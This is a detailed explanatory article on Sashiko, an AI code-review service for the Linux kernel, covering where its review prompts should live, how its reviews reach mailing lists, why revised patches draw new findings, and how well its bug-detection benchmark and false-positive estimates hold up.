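One argument for moving the prompts into the kernel tree is that developers could update them along with the code. Suppose a developer changes which lock protects a list of devices. The same patch could update the subsystem's guide (the prompt file for that subsystem), and a reviewer could ask for the update if the author forgot. In a separate repository, the guide might keep the old rule for months. A model that follows it could then report correct code as a bug, or accept code that takes the wrong lock. A copy in the tree would also match its kernel version, which helps people who review fixes for older releases.

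But the prompts have been changing much more often than the kernel is released, and tool-specific instructions would be a nuisance in the kernel tree. The facts about each subsystem would fit better there, though some may belong in the ordinary documentation instead.

Kicinski leaned that way in February. He disliked writing instructions for bots on top of documentation for people. The AI reviewers rarely consulted the kernel's documentation, or even the comments that describe the functions a patch calls, and he hoped Mason's changes would make them do so. Then it would be worth improving the documentation, "now that something (even if not someone) will finally read it". Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and edits LWN, observed less cheerfully that developers wrote this documentation only once a machine needed it, although new developers had needed it for decades.

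Mason had argued in January that LLMs use documents much as people do, so the old debates about where to put documentation also apply to prompts. His goal was for each subsystem to own its prompts. If a subsystem's developers weren't interested, he would include only details that were obviously correct, or not run reviews on their commits. By then, maintainers had contributed the guides for the scheduler, which decides what each processor runs next, and for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. Other developers had reviewed the details for BPF and block storage. Mason also agreed with the person he was replying to, who had suggested that such material should require a Reviewed-by tag from a maintainer with the right expertise.

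Amir Goldstein, a filesystem developer, pointed out that the guides' credibility depends on a few experts. A wrong rule in a guide can look as plausible as a right one, to a model and to most people. Only people who know the subsystem well can tell them apart, and they tend to be the overworked maintainers AI review is supposed to help.

### Who wrote the guides?

In April, a discussion of the Sashiko announcement turned to whether LLMs should write documentation. Ted Ts'o, a long-standing filesystem maintainer, warned that pasting an LLM's text into the kernel's documentation could raise copyright problems, though he thought developers could safely ignore the issue when an LLM only reviews code.

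The first part of Ts'o's worry was that the copyright status of LLM output isn't well defined. He believed that in Europe, machine-generated text isn't copyrighted, but a person's changes to it could be. He also thought that merging the result into code under the GPL would put the combined work under the GPL. The GPL is the kernel's licence, which lets people share and change the code but requires them to pass on the same rights. He stressed that he was speaking only about Europe and that he wasn't a lawyer.

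The second part was that the text might belong to somebody else. Ts'o said researchers had extracted 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model could likewise reproduce a paragraph from a published book about Linux, and a developer might add it to the kernel without recognising it. To avoid this, Ts'o proposed that the LLM list the functions and rules that the documentation leaves out, and that a person then write the missing text from scratch.

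Stoakes didn't think anyone was suggesting that LLMs should write documentation. He was very much against it because documentation needs expert input. He had recently rejected what he called AI slop about memory management. Mason told him that the subsystem guides in the review prompts were mostly AI-generated, and linked to one on memory management. Mason expected reviewers to find bugs and inaccuracies in the guides, but didn't think they were so wrong as to be useless.

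Stoakes hadn't known this. He took back his remark and conceded that Ts'o had a point. He agreed with Mason that the guides were still useful, and joked that the link was tempting him to start editing the file. He didn't say he now wanted AI-written text in the kernel's own documentation.

Mason's statements from January and April are compatible, since a maintainer may start from an AI draft or check one afterwards. But for guides that no expert has checked, they describe a rather circular process in which one LLM writes down a subsystem's rules and another uses them to judge people's patches. If the first LLM misreads the locking, the second may repeat the error with more confidence than it would have had without a guide.

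The copyright problem also complicates Mason's wish to move the prompts into the kernel tree. A copied paragraph there would be part of a project that companies ship in billions of devices and would be nearly impossible to remove from the recorded history, whereas in a separate repository it would be a problem only for that repository. Ts'o's method would avoid the risk, but somebody would have to rewrite most of the guides by hand.

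### What has been decided since

By October 2026 the prompts were still outside the kernel source tree. In a proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026), a kernel developers' meeting held on 5–7 October, a contributor complained that nobody was named as responsible for the prompts and that nothing checked whether they were right. The contributor had written guides for the kernel's 64-bit Arm code and for KVM, its system for running virtual machines.

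The proposal was to treat this material like code. Each subsystem's guide would have an owner listed in MAINTAINERS, the kernel source file that lists who is responsible for what. The owner could be someone other than the code's maintainer, which would spare the busiest people some work. Each claim in a guide would cite a specification or the source code, and each rule would come with a real patch whose correct verdict is already known.

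The last idea would work as a regression test, which checks that something still works after a change. Suppose a guide has a rule about releasing a lock before sleeping. The owner would attach an old patch that broke the rule, and after every edit to the guide, a script would have the model review that patch again to see whether it still catches the mistake. Because a model's answers vary, the owner would need to run the test several times and look at how often it passes. The owner would also need to include some correct patches, because otherwise a rule that made the model complain about everything would get a perfect score.

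The proposer argued that the model guesses where a guide lacks detail. A better model would guess less, but maintainers can fix only the guide. In April, Gushchin had concluded that the real answer was a better model, because he found that Sashiko missed more bugs when he made it more cautious and reported more false positives when he made it more creative. They can both be right, since a better model makes fewer mistakes with the information it has, but no model can work out an unwritten rule that the code doesn't reveal.

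### What happens to newcomers

Many kernel developers learned by reviewing other people's patches. A beginner who can't judge the design of a memory allocator can still notice that an error path doesn't free something. Finding such mistakes teaches beginners how the code works and shows maintainers who is paying attention. If Sashiko reports the same mistakes first, beginners have less to contribute, and some developers worry that the next generation of reviewers won't get the practice. In February, a Slashdot commenter argued more generally that people who leave the easy work to AI won't develop the skill for the hard work.

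AI review may be kinder to newcomers who submit patches. Another commenter imagined a beginner going through five rounds with a bot before any human saw the patch, so that maintainers would read three versions instead of eight. The numbers were invented, and nobody in that discussion claimed to have seen this happen. Someone else pointed out that it is nicer to hear about a mistake in private.

Kicinski's figures for networking are inconclusive. The average number of versions per series rose from 1.96 to 2.24 in the first cycle with full AI review, which he took as support for the impression that getting code merged had become harder. For patches posted on their own, the average fell from 1.37 to 1.32. Newcomers often start with a single small patch, so the extra rounds may have fallen mainly on experienced people with large series. But the averages don't show how many people gave up after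 a confusing AI review.

Private review also costs money. Kicinski recommended that individual contributors use Mason's prompts directly. Sashiko seemed to give better results than the prompts, though not in every respect, for those who had or could get API keys, which let a program use a company's model and bill an account for it. When he connected Sashiko to command-line models instead, the results were worse than with the prompts alone. An engineer whose employer pays for an API key can therefore get a better check before posting than a student can. Andrew Lunn, another networking reviewer, reminded Kharat about the "more mundane" tests that the networking subsystem runs on each patch, which contributors can also run themselves.

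### How much does the kernel depend on these companies?

The kernel has long relied on companies to pay for review. In Kicinski's statistics for the 7.0 cycle, employees of Red Hat and Meta, where Kicinski works, sent the most networking reviews. If a company stops paying a reviewer, the reviewer still knows the subsystem and may continue with a new employer, whereas an AI review service can stop on the day its budget runs out.

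Networking has especially close ties to Meta, which employs Mason and Kicinski and provided the August budget. By February, the networking developers had reduced one part of this dependence by moving their patch-testing system from Meta's computers to machines owned by the netdev foundation, although a shortage of memory chips had delayed the delivery of more. Unlike a donated server, which the foundation can keep for years, tokens have to be paid for again with every patch.

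Google and Meta are paying for separate services, so if one withdrew, some AI review would continue, at least for networking. Most other subsystems have only Google's service. If Google withdrew, their maintainers would have to find another sponsor or ask contributors to run reviews at their own expense.

The companies that supply the models also have some control over what the reviews contain. Moving from Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro improved the reviews a lot, with no change to the kernel and possibly none to the prompts. A supplier could also retire a model that worked or replace it with one that is worse at C. The open prompts make it fairly easy to switch suppliers, as networking's use of Claude shows. But if Kicinski is right about DMA, a driver-heavy subsystem that had to give up Gemini would start missing a whole class of bugs, and its maintainers might not notice for some time.

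## How do its reviews reach developers, and what happens when a patch is revised?

By default, Sashiko publishes its reviews on sashiko.dev and sends no email. Maintainers can ask for reviews to be emailed to their mailing list as well, and patch authors can run the program themselves before posting. When an author posts a new version of a patch, Sashiko reviews it again and may report problems that it missed the first time.

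### From the website to the inbox

At launch in March 2026, the website was the only place to read reviews. According to Gushchin, Konstantin Ryabitsev was already adding Sashiko support to b4, which kernel developers use to fetch and prepare patches. SeongJae Park was doing the same for hkml, a tool for working with the kernel's mailing lists.

Developers can forget to check the website for reviews. Mickaël Salaün works on Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files and other resources. Salaün found most of Sashiko's reviews of Landlock patches valuable but forgot several times to look for them. To discuss a review on the mailing list, developers have to copy it into an email. Gushchin said that some maintainers had been replying to patches by hand with links to the reviews, and had asked for Sashiko to send emails itself.

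In an April thread about DAMON's documentation, *[PATCH] Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile*, somebody forwarded a review by hand. The template for these emails has instructions to trim the recipient list, begin with a short verdict such as "sashiko found an issue. I will respin" (post a new version), and put the sender's own comments below the findings. The sender apparently missed a capitalised reminder to delete these instructions before sending. Forwarding lets a person filter out bad findings before they reach the list, but somebody has to do it for every patch.

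The same month, Buchwitz (2026), in *[PATCH net-next] docs*, proposed telling networking contributors to check the website themselves. They could then deal with the findings before a maintainer had to pass on the same questions. Buchwitz also proposed pointing them to tools for running AI reviews before posting.

### Reviewing a list without emailing it

Sashiko can review a mailing list's patches without sending that list any email. It can also review some patches sent to lists it doesn't follow, because authors often send the same patch to several lists.

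This caused some confusion in June, when Salaün drafted a change to turn on Sashiko's emails for the Linux Security Module (LSM) list, which covers Landlock and similar features. Salaün thought Sashiko was already reviewing most of the list's patches. Moore (2026), in *Sashiko reviews for the LSM mailing list*, replied that it probably wasn't following the list at all, and was only picking up patches that developers had also sent to a list it did follow.

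Moore didn't object to the emails, and had recently enabled Sashiko for the list of SELinux, another security module, as a trial. But he wanted Sashiko to review patches on the LSM list without emailing the list at first, so that people could look at the reviews and then decide. Salaün replied that almost nobody would visit the website, so this wouldn't be much of an experiment. He is probably right, since he liked the reviews himself but still forgot to check the website. Moore's concern was more about consent, because a bot that emails the list affects everyone who reads it.

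The flash memory developers had likewise been reading Sashiko's reviews of patches that also went to other lists. In June, Raynal (2026) proposed in *Sashiko to track linux-mtd* that their own list be added to those it tracks.

The procedure for adding a mailing list has become more formal. In March, a developer who asked how to do it in a thread started by irogers was advised to email Gushchin. By May, the email settings were in a public file on GitHub, where developers could propose changes. Gushchin said that every email policy then in use had come from maintainers and that he didn't impose his own preferences.

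At launch, Sashiko reviewed patches from LKML and several other lists. By May 2026 it covered about 48 lists besides LKML. On 16 June, Salaün counted 41 lists in the file of email settings. The May figure probably counts all lists whose patches Sashiko reviewed, whether or not it emailed them, so the lower June figure doesn't mean that it had lost seven lists. In October, Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, described Sashiko as running on "many of the kernel's mailing lists" but gave no number.

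### Who gets the email?

A list that wants email has several more choices to make. Raynal shared the project's guide for maintainers with the flash-memory developers, and followed up with three questions:

- Should Sashiko reply to everyone, only the author, or a list of chosen people?
- Should there be an embargo (presumably a delay before the email goes out)?
- Should Sashiko send an email when it finds nothing wrong?

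Raynal favoured having Sashiko reply to everyone, without an embargo, and send an email even when it found no problems in a patch. In the same thread, Walle (2026) preferred that Sashiko write only to the maintainers, who would forward the useful comments, because patch authors might respond to wrong suggestions. Kuwano (2026) also leaned towards this approach.

Sending reviews only to the patch's author reduces mailing-list traffic, but it can confuse everyone else. Sean Christopherson, a KVM maintainer, had been answering sashiko-bot's feedback before he noticed that most recipients of the original patch couldn't see that feedback. They might report the same bug again. Gushchin replied that the list's maintainers had configured it that way. He added that Sashiko could reply to everyone, but some "very vocal anti-AI folks" might object.

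Danilo Krummrich was concerned that an author who gets a private review might change the patch to satisfy Sashiko and post a second version, leaving the other reviewers to wonder why it changed. He wanted private reviews to include a request that authors raise the findings on the mailing list before acting on them. Gushchin was willing to add this but thought it simpler to copy the mailing list on the reviews, so that there was "a second pair of eyes".

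The KVM list settled on a compromise. Christopherson (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Email reviews from Sashiko enabled for kvm@*, explained on 22 May that Sashiko would email the patch's author and copy the list, but not everyone else who had received the patch. Authors didn't have to reply unless the maintainers of their part of KVM said otherwise.

Christopherson originally wanted emails only for KVM on x86 processors. But more than 30 maintainers shared the mailing list, and Gushchin said Sashiko could apply settings only to a whole list. He suggested using the entries in the MAINTAINERS file instead, but wasn't sure what to do if a small subsystem wanted emails and the larger one above it didn't. Christopherson thought it would be easier for people to filter out emails they didn't want, and asked the other KVM maintainers to opt in together.

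One of them, Janosch Frank, would have preferred at most one email per thread, with a link to the findings. Christopherson objected that people would still have to open the website and copy the text back into the thread. That seems a fair objection if they want to discuss the findings, but a link would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether there are any.

As of May, when a patch was sent to several lists with different settings, Sashiko combined the settings. If one list's settings sent reviews to the author and another's sent them to everyone, everyone would presumably get them. Gushchin hoped to identify a patch's main list and follow its settings, but said this wouldn't always be possible. For example, the Rust list receives patches to Rust code from all over the kernel, including from subsystems that haven't opted in.

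Even people who opt out may see the reviews. Krzysztof Kozlowski, another maintainer, had sent a patch to stop getting the emails, but b4 still downloaded them with the rest of each discussion. Kozlowski wanted Sashiko to send reviews only to people who had asked for them, and never to a whole mailing list. Gushchin disagreed because some subsystems had asked for reviews to go to their lists.

Emails about clean patches caused the angriest argument. In May, some of them included a Reviewed-by tag, as if a person had approved the patch. Kozlowski pointed out that under the kernel's documentation the tag is a reviewer's statement of opinion, and argued that a tool can't be a reviewer. Guenter Roeck, who trusted Sashiko's feedback more than most human reviews, wanted an explicit rule before accepting that argument. Gushchin paused the tags the same day. He accepted a suggestion to report good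 news in ordinary text, which maintainers' tools wouldn't parse as a tag.

### Why does a new version get new complaints?

By May 2026 Chuck Lever, who maintains the kernel's NFS server, had reposted one 18-patch series seven or eight times because Sashiko kept reporting new problems. Eight postings come to 144 patch emails, not counting replies.

Some new findings are expected when a patch is revised, because a fix can introduce another bug. Sashiko's output also varies between runs, according to the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the documentation for a version available by August, so it can report a new problem in code that hasn't changed.

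In an agentic review, the model's partly random choices affect what it reads next. In one run, it may start by looking up a function's callers and find that one of them holds the wrong lock. In another, it may start with the function's error handling and never open the file containing that caller. The later stages can vary too, so a concern the model dismisses in one run may reach the final report in the next.

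Repeated reviews are annoying but useful when the bugs they find are real. Suppose a series contains ten bugs, and each review has a 50% chance of finding any one of them. The first review finds about five, and the second finds two or three more. If the author fixes each bug as it turns up, there is still a 48% chance that at least one remains after four reviews. Most of the bugs have been fixed by then, so later reviews should find fewer and fewer.

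False positives don't run out like this. Suppose Sashiko makes a mistaken or trivial complaint about 10% of flawless patches. It would then pass all 18 patches in a flawless series only 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, of the time. An author who kept reposting until Sashiko had no complaints would need between six and seven reviews on average, without a single bug to fix. (These rates are invented too, and real runs, like the separate stages, aren't fully independent.)

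Requiring a clean Sashiko review before merging would be unwise. When proposing to add the flash memory mailing list to Sashiko, Raynal said that developers needn't follow every recommendation and that "we are not looking for an empty Sashiko response for merging".

Christoph Hellwig, a longtime filesystem and storage developer, objected to having to go through the mailing list for every review. Everyone on the list receives the whole series again, even if the author posted it mainly to get Sashiko's review. Human reviewers may also start reviewing a version that the author is about to replace.

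Paolo Bonzini, a KVM maintainer, suggested that authors send a quick reply to confirm they have read Sashiko's review and say whether they are waiting a few days for human comments before posting again. The reply was optional, but Bonzini did expect authors to list the changes in each new version and identify the ones that came from Sashiko. Stoakes had already done something similar in March, when the list of changes in the third version of a memory-management series included the issues that Sashiko had correctly raised.

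### Can Sashiko be made more consistent?

One reply to these complaints was that human reviewers vary too, and many authors have had a maintainer object to something in version five of a patch that was already there in version one. But a human reviewer can usually remember having accepted a piece of code, while Sashiko can raise the same point again even if the author explained it well the last time.

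Another suggestion was to run several reviews and merge the results. With the invented 50% chance from above, five runs would find about 97% of the bugs before the author had to post a second version. They would also use five times as many tokens, or 315 million for all 18 patches at 3.5 million per patch review. The merged report would need careful filtering to remove the false positives from all five runs.

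The networking subsystem has used several models since August. This may catch more bugs in the first round, but the next version of a patch may still get different findings.

Sashiko could also use the differences between versions to leave out minor complaints. Suppose version four of a series changes only patch 7, and Sashiko finds a slightly misleading code comment in patch 12 for the first time. It could omit that complaint because the author has already been through three rounds of review. It should still report a newly found use-after-free in patch 12, because memory corruption is just as harmful when found late. This approach would depend heavily on the severity grades, so a serious bug graded "low" could be left out of the email.

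None of the eleven stages in version 0.2.5 compares a patch with its previous version.

### Running it before posting

Developers can address Hellwig's complaint most directly by running Sashiko before they post. They can commit their changes, run `sashiko review`, fix what it finds and run it again without bothering anyone else. The command also accepts a range of commits, so it can review a whole series.

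Sashiko 0.2.1 could already run local reviews, but its documentation introduced the server first and mentioned local reviews as a feature of the command-line tool. By version 0.2.5, they had become the recommended way to use the program. A local review requires an API key but not the server or its database, and it sends no email to the mailing lists.

Christian Brauner, another filesystem maintainer, pointed out that a clean local run doesn't guarantee a clean public review. The public service may find other bugs in the same patch because the model's analysis can vary between runs, or because the service may be using a different model, newer prompts or a larger token limit. For example, an author could check a driver with Claude and get a clean result, and then a public review using Gemini could report a DMA mistake.

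Local runs should still save time. With the same hypothetical 50% chance of finding each bug per run, three private runs would find about seven in eight bugs, leaving one or two of the original ten for the public review. Authors who can afford only one run would have about five left.

### Wordy reviews and known issues

Developers also complained that Sashiko's reviews were wordy. In the memory-management sample described earlier, findings about the submitted changes averaged 74 words. Two findings of that length on each of Lever's 18 patches would come to nearly 2,700 words, not counting the quoted code, and the author might have to read a similar amount for the next version.

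Some of this length is useful, because a one-line warning about a possible deadlock would leave the patch's author to work out which two locks are involved. Reporting fewer trivial problems would probably help more than shortening each review. Gushchin acknowledged at launch that Sashiko sometimes nitpicks or reports too many low-value issues, and he expected better prompts to help in many cases.

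Ted Ts'o wanted a way to mark known issues, so that Sashiko wouldn't keep telling developers about problems they had already examined.

Bonzini's workaround was to add a comment to the code. Code that Sashiko misinterprets might also confuse a person, and an explanatory comment will often help with both. The model reads the surrounding code in every review, so its input will still include the comment when the patch is revised. For example, if a function doesn't check for a null pointer because its only caller already has, a short comment explaining this could prevent the same false positive in later reviews.

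This works less well for a real bug that developers plan to fix later, since they may not want to clutter the source with notes for a bot. A wrong or outdated comment could also lead the model to dismiss a correct concern. One reply in the KVM discussion suggested sending a single message for the whole series, noting which problems predate the patch and briefly explaining any false positives. Other people would then know that the author had looked at the findings, although Sashiko might still repeat them. The documentation for version 0.2.5 doesn't mention a list of known issues in its description of the review steps.

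### Sending corrections back

At launch, Gushchin asked people to report problems on GitHub or by email. Two days later, Stoakes asked whether reviewers could mark which parts of a review were useful and which were noise, and Gushchin answered "Not yet". Stoakes wanted buttons for this on the website, but both recognized that they would require user accounts. Gushchin feared they would end up recreating JIRA, which is a commercial system for tracking bugs and other tasks.

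He preferred email, since developers already reply to reviews that way. He planned to have Sashiko recognise and analyse their replies, and thought it might even adjust its own prompts with some human supervision. This would also have suited Stoakes, who was happy to give feedback but only had time if it took little effort.

By May the reviews had a separate mailing list, and according to the documentation for version 0.2.5, developers should send their replies there. A second list is for general feedback and discussion of the prompts. The documentation still doesn't describe any automatic learning from replies.

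Gushchin said that he couldn't fix every false positive but hoped to deal with common themes. When Krummrich told him in May that the reviews seemed less good for Rust than for C, Gushchin asked whether the problem was more false positives or more missed bugs, and whether there were any patterns. It is much easier to write a prompt that addresses a mistake Sashiko makes when reviewing every Rust driver than one that appears in one run but not the next.

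## How many bugs does Sashiko find?

In Google's tests, Sashiko found a little over half of 1,000 known kernel bugs in March 2026, and about three quarters of nearly 1,000 in November with a newer model. Human reviewers had missed all of them. Google has also linked Sashiko to more than 2,000 commits in the mainline kernel. The number of bugs Sashiko keeps out of the kernel is much harder to work out, because a bug that the author fixes before merging often leaves no trace in the commit.

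### The test on 1,000 known bugs

To test Sashiko, Gushchin's team took the last 1,000 mainline commits with a Fixes: tag, followed each tag back to the commit that introduced the bug, and had Sashiko review that commit as if someone had just posted it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs. A couple of months earlier, the figure had been in the low 30s.

Suppose one of the 1,000 commits fixes the driver leak from the start of this article. Its tag names the commit that first added the driver. Sashiko gets that commit without the fix and has to notice that one line is missing from perhaps a thousand new ones.

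According to the Sashiko documentation for version 0.1.6, the program that runs the test waits for the reviews to finish and then has an AI judge compare the findings with a written description of each real bug. The judge marks the bug as detected, partially detected or missed, and explains its decision so that a person can check it. For example, if the description is "the error path doesn't free the command buffer", a finding about that leak should count as detected, while a finding about a misleading variable name in the same function should count as a miss. Partial detection presumably covers cases such as a review that points to the right line but gets the consequence wrong.

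The documentation gives only the overall score of 53.6%, so it's unclear whether partial detections count towards it. The judge may also have counted some missed bugs as found. If it did so for one in ten of the bugs Sashiko missed, a true score of 48.4% would be reported as 53.6%.

With 1,000 bugs, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.536 × 0.464 / 1000) ≈ 0.031

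If we treat these bugs as a random sample of similar ones, the true rate is probably between 50.5% and 56.7%. This range accounts for chance in which bugs were sampled, but not for mistakes by the judge.

The rise from the low 30s is far too big to be luck. But if the team kept adjusting the prompts and testing them on the same bugs, some of the improvement may be specific to those bugs. Gushchin didn't mention taking the usual precaution, which is to set some bugs aside and test on them only at the end.

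### Why humans scored zero

Gushchin expected some people to find 53% unimpressive, but pointed out that human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs. The documentation even describes Sashiko as "in some sense" already above the human level. This comparison is unfair because the sample included only bugs that had passed human review, so humans were bound to score zero.

Suppose developers post patches containing 1,000 bugs, and human reviewers catch 800 of them. The other 200 get into the kernel, and somebody eventually fixes them and adds Fixes: tags. Sashiko then finds 107 of these 200. We still don't know how it would have done on the other 800. It might have found nearly all of them, or it might have missed 300 that any experienced maintainer would notice. If we tested it only on bugs that maintainers had caught and Sashiko had missed, Sashiko would score zero and the maintainers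 100%.

"Missed by human reviewers" also covers bugs in patches that hardly anyone read. Many commits have no Reviewed-by tag, and some of the bugs in the test probably came from patches that only the author and the maintainer had read. Sashiko may have found those bugs simply because it gave the patches another review.

For a fair comparison, Sashiko and people who couldn't see its findings would have to review the same newly posted patches separately. Researchers would then wait a year or two to see which other bugs turned up. This would take a lot of maintainers' time, which the kernel is short of.

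Still, the test measures roughly what matters to a maintainer deciding whether to turn Sashiko on. Maintainers will keep reviewing patches anyway, so they mostly want to know how many of the bugs they miss Sashiko would catch. In March, it caught about half of such bugs in the test.

### What a perfect reviewer would score

Even a perfect reviewer probably couldn't score 100%, because the test includes everything with a Fixes: tag, even build failures and performance problems that reading the code rarely reveals. To their credit, Gushchin's team kept these in, though dropping them would have raised the score.

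Fixes: tags are sometimes wrong, too. A developer may blame the commit that moved faulty code to another file, when an older commit introduced the fault. The judge would then grade Sashiko on finding a bug that the patch didn't introduce.

The score also gives every bug equal weight. A Fixes: tag can appear on a fix for a wrong error message or for a bug that lets an ordinary user take over the machine. Sashiko could improve its score by finding more bugs of the first kind, which would help the kernel much less than finding more of the second.

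The sample also includes only bugs that people had noticed by early 2026. A crash on common laptops gets fixed quickly, while a rare race between two processors may go unnoticed for ten years. If Sashiko is worse at finding obscure bugs, it finds less than 53.6% of kernel bugs in general. But it could just as well be better at finding them, since it can detect a bug before any machine crashes.

Finally, the benchmark's detection rate doesn't account for false positives. A tool that listed every possible problem with every patch would score extremely well and be useless. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, a comment on LWN, called the testing against known bugs one of the most valuable parts of Sashiko, more valuable than the software that runs the model. Another reader, iabervon, replied that this testing doesn't show whether Sashiko's reviews lead to new bugs. Developers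 might change correct code because of a convincing but mistaken comment, and if this introduced more bugs than Sashiko caught, the kernel would get worse. Paf thought this concern was overblown. It would take a lot of bad advice to cancel out the benefit of catching half of the missed bugs, but the benchmark can't rule this out, because nobody edits code in response to the reviews in the benchmark.

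### Had the model already seen the fixes?

The kernel's history is public, and companies train LLMs on public code. If Gemini's training data included a fix, it may also have included the message explaining what was wrong with the earlier commit. Sashiko could then find the bug partly because Gemini had memorized the explanation. This is called contamination, and it would make Sashiko look better in the test than it is on new patches.

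Neither Gushchin's announcement nor the Linux Foundation's documentation for version 0.2.5 addresses the problem. Using the last 1,000 fixes probably helped in March, since a model can't have trained on a fix written after its training data was collected. The bugs themselves may be much older, but seeing buggy code in training is less of a problem than seeing an explanation of the bug. Comparing the scores for fixes from before and after the end of the training data would be an easy way to check this.

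The fixes could also leak through Sashiko's search tools, which can look at related commits. If the test's copy of the kernel includes later history, the model could come across the fix while looking for something else. A careful test would hide everything newer than the patch under review. The README files for 0.1.6 and 0.2.5 don't mention whether the benchmark does this.

Google has taken more care over contamination elsewhere. Google DeepMind (2026) tested 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding security bugs, on code changes to the Chrome browser. The test used vulnerabilities that had not been made public, so neither Google's models nor its competitors' could have been trained on descriptions of them. Sashiko's developers could do something similar by testing each new model on bugs fixed in the previous few weeks.

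I would guess that memorization accounts for only a small part of the 53.6%, because the kernel has well over a million commits and a model is unlikely to have memorized most of them in any detail. This guess becomes less reliable as the test bugs get older.

### Results with newer and different models

*Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a much higher score from Google's November account. With Gemini 4 Carbon, Sashiko found 75.8% of nearly 1,000 historical bugs that had passed expert review. If this is roughly the same set as in March, the share of missed bugs fell by almost half, from 46.4% to 24.2%. It would also mean that at most about a quarter of the bugs can't be found by reading, assuming the judge was right and the model hadn't memorized the fixes.

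Contamination is a bigger worry here. If Google reused the March bugs, their fixes had been public for at least eight months by the November account, and Carbon, a newer model, may have trained on those fixes.

The model probably doesn't explain all of the increase in the score, because Sashiko had also changed. By November it planned each review, choosing which checks a patch needed and how much reasoning to use for each. It also sent uncertain concerns to separate agents for checking.

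In *Two Hours of Carbon*, paddo (2026) tested Carbon on fixes to an ordinary software project. It wrote more tokens than any other model paddo had tried and used up the quota of a $99.99 plan in two hours. Google's input price was due to double on 1 December, from $2 to $4 per million tokens. At the new price, a review that reads 3.5 million tokens would cost up to $14, although caching could make it far cheaper.

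Google released Carbon to the general public on 10 November, eight days before publishing the score. Most of the reviews that developers received in 2026 therefore came from older models, so the 75.8% score is a poor guide to how many bugs those reviews caught.

The documentation for version 0.2.5 lists compatible models from several other suppliers but gives a detection rate only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kicinski said that Gemini and Claude find different things, which suggests that using both would find more than either alone, though he didn't measure how much more. Both published scores come from Google, which built Sashiko and supplies Gemini. The benchmark program is open source, so a university group that can pay for tokens could run it on a new set of fixes.

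### Bugs credited to Sashiko

Kernel commit messages mentioned Sashiko 140 times in the seven weeks after its launch. By November, according to Mitchell, Google had linked it to more than 2,000 mainline commits, in drivers, networking, graphics, memory management, virtualisation and the core kernel. That is about 57 a week since the launch, compared with 20 a week at the start. Google may have counted differently, but Sashiko was also reviewing many more mailing lists by then.

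These counts leave out many of the bugs that Sashiko catches before merging. When authors revise a patch, they usually describe the changes below a line of three dashes, and git discards that description when a maintainer applies the patch. So an author can write "v3: fix the leak Sashiko found", and the official history will contain the corrected code but not the note. Someone who runs Sashiko privately may not mention it anywhere.

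A bug that was already in the kernel is easier to count, because it needs its own fix, and developers often name the person or tool that reported it in the commit message. In the memory-management sample in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, only about 9% of findings concerned such bugs. The commit counts may therefore miss most of what Sashiko does. But a commit that mentions Sashiko doesn't always fix a serious bug, and the developer might even have mentioned it to explain why a finding was wrong.

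Google also linked Sashiko to more than 500 of the kernel's CVEs in 2026. A CVE is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. The kernel's developers assign these numbers after a fix reaches a stable release, and they assign them to many bugs because almost any kernel bug might help an attacker. Most of the 500 were therefore probably bugs that had already reached users, rather than ones Sashiko caught before release. The total is also less striking when compared with the figure in the Tom's Hardware article *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, since the kernel has a new release about every two months.

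One early bug that Sashiko caught before merging was in a patch posted on 18 March, the day after the launch. In a Hacker News discussion of the launch, one reader linked to Sashiko's review of the patch, and another called the review really useful and blamed many kernel bugs on people adding early returns. The bug was apparently of the same kind as the one in the invented sensor driver. This mistake is easy to make because the lines the author forgot about aren't in the patch.

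Stoakes's memory-management series from the same month is better evidence that a review changed the code. Torvalds has seen harder cases, and Mitchell quotes him describing some reports as "deep and subtle, and the AI is 100% correct".

### Are fewer bugs getting into the kernel?

If Sashiko catches many bugs before merging, fewer commits should need fixes afterwards. Google measured the share of commits that needed a follow-up fix within 60 days. It averaged 3.4% over the 18 releases before Sashiko, then fell to 2.8% for Linux 7.1 and 2.2% for Linux 7.2. Linux 7.2 had 16,418 commits, so the drop from 3.4% to 2.2% means about 200 fewer commits needed a fix.

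Google cautioned that it couldn't attribute the whole decline to Sashiko. Developers had posted many of the patches in 7.1 before Sashiko existed or within a few weeks of its launch, so it can hardly explain all of the first drop. BPF and networking already had AI reviews from Mason's prompts. Posch also described networking reviews that used several models, but they came too late to contribute to the decline, because Kicinski announced the budget for them only in August, the month 7.2 came out.

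The mix of patches may have changed too. If people with LLMs sent in thousands of tiny, safe fixes, the percentage of commits needing repairs would fall even if review hadn't improved. But the same people were also hunting for bugs, which should have exposed more mistakes within 60 days and pushed the percentage up. It would help to know how much the figure varied over the 18 earlier releases. If one of them had also been at 2.2%, the result for 7.2 would be much less interesting.

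Google also grouped 21,500 commits by what Sashiko had reported about them. Only 0.9% of those with a clean review needed a follow-up fix within 60 days, against 7.6% of those that maintainers merged despite a critical warning. Sashiko's verdict clearly helps predict which patches will need fixes, but so would the length of the patch. A one-line spelling correction will nearly always get a clean review and never need fixing, while a new 3,000-line driver is likely to get a warning and to have bugs, whether or not the warning was right. Some follow-up fixes may also have been written because somebody read Sashiko's warning after the merge. A more useful comparison would match patches of similar size in the same subsystem and check whether each follow-up fix repaired the problem that Sashiko had reported.

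## How often is Sashiko wrong, and what does that cost?

Estimates of how often Sashiko's findings are wrong range from about one in ten to about one in two. Some are based on counts of different things, and others on people's experience.

In the largest count, from May 2026, Gushchin analysed 1,500 email threads and classified about 85% of findings as true, 10% as false and the rest as low-value. Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management subsystem, had made a much smaller count in March, in the discussion of a patch series by Stoakes (2026), *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*. Stoakes disputed Morton's conclusion and gave his own estimate. Matthew Brost, a graphics developer, gave another in April.

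| Who | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko's documentation | Findings checked by hand, number not given | Under 20% false, mostly a "gray zone" |
| Morton, March | Emails pointing authors to a Sashiko review | About 60% led to changes |
| Stoakes, March | Single comments on memory-management patches, from experience | About 50% valid |
| Brost, April | Graphics patches, from experience | About 50% right |
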